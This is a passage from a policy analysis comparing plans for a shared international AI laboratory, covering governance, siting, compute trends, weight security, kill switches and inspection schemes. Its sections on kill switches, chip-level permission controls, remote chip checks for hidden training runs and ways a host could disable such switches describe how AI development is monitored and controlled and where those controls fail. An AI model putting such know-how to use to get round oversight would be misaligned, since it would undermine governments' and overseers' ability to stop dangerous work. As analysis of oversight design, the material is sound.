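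Under this plan, a board of national representatives would set strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment, and an executive director would run the laboratory. Sensitive work would stay at a central facility, while partner institutions across Europe would run other programmes so that more countries benefited. Spreading the work this way is fairly harmless because separate research programmes, unlike the stages of a rocket, do not have to fit together. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that governments with too much influence over funding might favour their own industries. They recommend ESA's division of power between its council and its director general as a model. However, ESA's members accept that division alongside juste retour, and governments paying for an AI laboratory might want a similar guarantee.

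Countries that host the hub or a campus might pay extra, for instance by financing their own buildings. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be founding members, with full access to the most sensitive models. Other countries could pay less for access to less sensitive work. The members could suspend or expel a country for leaking technology, which would be easier than at ITER, where each member makes parts that the others need. Expelling a country that hosted a campus would still be difficult.

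CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, wants governments to found a single centre by treaty. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes a similar case and accuses the Commission of using CERN's name for much less ambitious schemes. The Commission's RAISE scheme is a virtual institute that connects existing researchers and resources, which avoids a contest over a main site. A single centre would be easier to secure and inspect than a network, but governments would have to agree on its site before it could open.

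The joint laboratory that seven European countries launched in December 2026 is much smaller than any of those proposed. It has private commitments of €160 million a year, plus public computing time, while Juijn and colleagues called for about €10 billion a year.

### Plans with an American majority

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and access to the chip supply chain. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

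The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme. Each ally's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its firms can bid for and when it gets its aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. An AI partnership would start with a pilot and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, much as CERN's members have approved one accelerator at a time.

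Belfield expects the US government to consult its partners but make the decisions itself, because formal voting could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. The allies' influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave. That freedom would probably give them less influence each year, since a country that left could withhold future money and researchers but could not take back the data centres it had helped pay for.

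*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as work in progress, gives the allies more formal power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training the most advanced models outside the project, hire one or more companies to develop AI, and put half the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

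Countries' votes would depend on how much they invested. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that joined later, or followed the rules without joining, would hold part of the remaining 33%, and private investors could hold some of it without voting. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If private investors held 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and would need only the agreement of five other founders to make a major decision.

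Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a model based on Intelsat, the international organization that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to investment only when a country's firms offered competitive prices and quality. Its satellites covered every continent within five years.

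Intelsat avoided what would probably be the hardest issue for an AI laboratory, where to build it, because its satellites were in orbit and each member could own a ground station. The allies accepted American dominance partly because the United States promised to renegotiate the terms, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. Forethought likewise proposes postponing a permanent agreement, until no later than 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. But a country that already controlled most of an AGI project might have much less reason to give up power than the United States had over satellites.

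| | European plan | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | One to five European campuses | United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Control | Board of member states | US government, after consulting allies | Weighted votes, with a US majority |
| How members benefit | Research programmes, models and shared revenue | Subcontracts and access to models | Returns on investment and access to models |
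| Main safeguards | Expert boards | Possible inspection by a separate agency | Kill switches and shared control of the model |

### How compute differs from an accelerator

Physicists must install their detectors at an accelerator, but AI researchers can work remotely, as LUMI's users do. Governments could therefore put the researchers in one country and the machines in others without making the work much harder. Juijn and colleagues note that in the United States most of the talent is in California, while many of the data centres are in Arizona.

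Hosting the hub might be worth more to a country than hosting a data centre. The European plan allows for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 each, or €1.5 billion a year, much of which would go to people living near the hub. A data centre needs a lot of land and electricity but relatively few workers once it is running. Countries with cheap power might still want one, but it may not compensate them for losing the researchers.

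Delay matters more for compute than for most physical facilities. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). At that rate, if a dispute over a project's site lasted 18 months, the fixed amount of computing power it planned to buy would fall to a quarter of its original share of quarterly sales. The table applies the same rate to some earlier delays.

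| Delay | Earlier case of about that length | Relative size of a fixed purchase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | Extra time for medium-sized gigafactory bids | 81% |
| 5 months | Choosing Geneva for CERN | 68% |
| 18 months | ITER's deadlock between Cadarache and Rokkasho | 25% |
| 2 years | Choosing a site for JET | 16% |
| 5 years | Choosing a site for the European synchrotron | 1% |

The last row assumes that the market keeps growing at this rate for five years, which is far from certain. The European plan came out in September 2024. If the trend has continued, its 200,000 units would now be about an eighth as large relative to quarterly sales as when the plan came out.

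Committing to a fixed budget instead of a fixed amount of computing power would reduce the loss, because a later purchase gets newer chips. If computing power per euro doubles every two years, the same budget buys about 1.7 times as much after 18 months, so the purchase falls to 42% of its original relative size instead of 25%. The rest of the loss comes from other buyers spending more.

Buying the chips before agreeing on a site would be worse. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so 18 months in storage would waste more than a third of it. Belfield suggests ordering the next generation of chips in advance, which makes sense if the members have already chosen a site or can rent space elsewhere.

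Additional campuses also create more places where a model could be stolen. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model if they have enough computing power. If every site held a full copy and had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites would be nearly 10%. An accelerator has no equivalent problem, because a collider cannot be copied as a file.

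RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of AI developers from level 1, which can stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the most capable governments. Juijn and colleagues propose levels 3 to 4 for sensitive work, and possibly level 5 later. Belfield notes that no company had reached even level 3 by 2024. The higher levels could require intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel, and government facilities often exclude foreign nationals. A multinational laboratory could hardly exclude them. Vetting might also reject more applicants from some member states than from others, which would give members that expected a fair share of the posts a new reason to complain.

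### What a host could do to the models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not need to own the models or seize any computers to do this. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

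A shared laboratory in the United States could face a similar order. US allies that had paid for much of the work might then lose access to the result, perhaps just when they needed it. The founding agreement could exempt the laboratory from such orders, much as CERN's agreements give it immunities. But the United States would have to give up a power it had recently used, over a technology it treats as a matter of national security.

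Forethought would limit this power by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if that proves technically possible. Any six founders together could decrypt them, so six of the eight allies could in principle recover the model without American consent and run it in a data centre outside the United States. But the voting rules would not allow them to deploy it, because no coalition could reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States. The weights would also have to be protected while the model was running, because chips cannot use encrypted weights.

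A European host would control the laboratory's site, but the laboratory would still depend on American chips. If the United States stopped selling replacements, the laboratory would lose most of its machines within a few years as they wore out. Belfield also discusses chips that would stop working without regular signed permission from another party. Such a system could help enforce a safety agreement, but it could also let the supplier's government shut down a laboratory on another continent.

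Other members could limit a host's power by keeping some capacity elsewhere. This is a better reason for a second campus than national prestige, and it resembles Galileo's need for a backup control centre. Two or three campuses might be enough, though, and each one's copy of the model would need protection.

### Who could stop a training run

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If a run uses several campuses and one host cuts off the power to its campus, the run normally stops, but the operators can restart it on the remaining machines from the latest copy. A single host could therefore interrupt the run but not end it. If all the machines and copies were in one country, that host could end the run, but the other members would have to rely on it to do so.

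Petropoulos and colleagues would give the board of member states the power to approve major increases in scale, on the advice of independent experts. The board could use this power to stop a dangerous training run before it started. The power would be less useful during a run, because the board would normally receive only quarterly reports and would stay out of daily operations. The executive director could presumably act faster, but would have the most to lose by admitting that an expensive project had gone wrong.

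Some of the chip features that Belfield describes could prevent a run from starting until every participating government approved it. This would give each member a veto, which would be safer than trusting one government but could easily become a bargaining tool. A country might refuse to approve a harmless run until it got a larger share of the computing time, much as Germany used its position in the dispute over CERN's accelerator.

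Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches at the data centres. The switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they could also end a dangerous run. How well they worked would depend on how many governments had to act together. Suppose each government decides independently and would press the switch with 80% probability in a real emergency and 5% in a false alarm.

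| Governments needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Almost 100% | 37% |
| 3 of 9 | Almost 100% | 0.8% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | About 1 in a million |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | Practically zero |

A low threshold above one looks best here. Real governments would see much of the same evidence and put pressure on one another, so both kinds of mistake would be more common than in the table. They would also need time to consult. A reasonable compromise might be to let any member pause a run for a few days but require several to stop it for longer. A short pause would do far less harm than a mistaken shutdown, and it would give inspectors time to look at the evidence.

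A switch of this kind is unreliable if the host's engineers can disconnect it. The other members would need staff at the site, or hardware that made tampering obvious. They would also need control over the saved copies of the model, or the operators could resume the run somewhere else.

### Who would inspect the laboratory

A laboratory can do some of the checking itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that one team estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development and a separate team manage the risks. This would reduce the temptation to report only good news. But both teams would work for the same project, and its leaders could ignore an unwelcome estimate.

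The boards in the European plan have a similar weakness. The member states would appoint the independent experts on the Scaling and Deployment Board, which would help write the laboratory's safety rules, share responsibility for enforcing them, and audit how well they worked. The board would therefore partly audit its own work. Petropoulos and colleagues say the member states' own board would operate "without formal external oversight", although they expect the laboratory to follow the safety practices the AI Act requires.

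The obvious outside regulator in Europe is the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. But it is part of the European Commission, which would help fund the laboratory and might hold a tie-breaking vote on its board. In the American plans, the government most likely to regulate the project would also control it. Neither regulator would be as independent as the French nuclear regulator that refused ITER permission to weld its vessel.

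Belfield separately proposes national rules that come closer to ITER's hold points. Developers would have to tell a regulator about a large training run in advance and submit a risk assessment. At a later stage, the rules might also require the regulator to approve a run before it began, and independent testers could examine the model before release. If these rules also covered a public laboratory, its directors could not start a large training run and negotiate afterwards.

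An AI laboratory with campuses in several countries would probably have several regulators. CERN operated for decades before its two host states agreed on common radiation oversight, but the AI laboratory would need a joint agreement before its first large run. That agreement should let inspectors in each country see records from the others, because a regulator who saw only the local part of a large run might think it harmless.

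Belfield proposes a separate International AI Agency that could oversee the laboratory, the transfer of finished models and the companies that received them. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In one proposed check, inspectors would send randomly chosen chips a puzzle to solve. A late answer could mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspectors would not have to see what it was computing. Belfield thinks a cluster spread over several countries would be harder to monitor, and would make it harder to convince rivals that no secret run was under way.

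### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI would prefer an inspectorate without a laboratory. They would first set binding limits on what anyone may build, then create the inspectorate to check that countries respect them. They argue that a new public laboratory would start well behind the leading companies, that those companies are unlikely to merge into it, and that even an excellent laboratory would not stop others from training a dangerous model.

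An inspectorate would avoid most of the bargaining over sites and contracts. It would need offices, experts and perhaps a modest computer for testing models, so its host would gain relatively little. Governments might still argue about posts, but these would number in the hundreds, and there would be no factory work or tens of billions of euros of equipment to argue over.

The main weakness of an international AI inspectorate is that countries can refuse to cooperate. Lawfare cites the difficulties that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks an inspectorate could find and check the largest data centres but would not be enough to prevent international crises. Brundage has also argued for a shared laboratory, so people who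 see value in inspection may also support a laboratory.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that limits on hardware would work indefinitely, because better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available machines. Inspectors who counted large data centres could then miss the most dangerous work, and a laboratory with the biggest cluster would no longer have a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues also question whether governments would accept the monitoring that a worldwide halt would require.

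A laboratory could give countries a reason to accept inspection, for example by offering computing time only to those that let inspectors in. Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips in the same way. Such incentives seem more promising than relying on goodwill, but they work best on countries that cannot make the chips themselves. The United States, where much of the riskiest work takes place, would have less to lose by refusing.

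On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover independent checks, human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

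In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal. "Independent checks" could mean anything from voluntary audits to inspectors with a legal right to enter a data centre, and a voluntary version would be much easier for the G20 to accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. All three detailed laboratory plans include Britain as a likely partner, but if the talks are slow, it may be some time before British law gives any regulator the power to refuse a training run.
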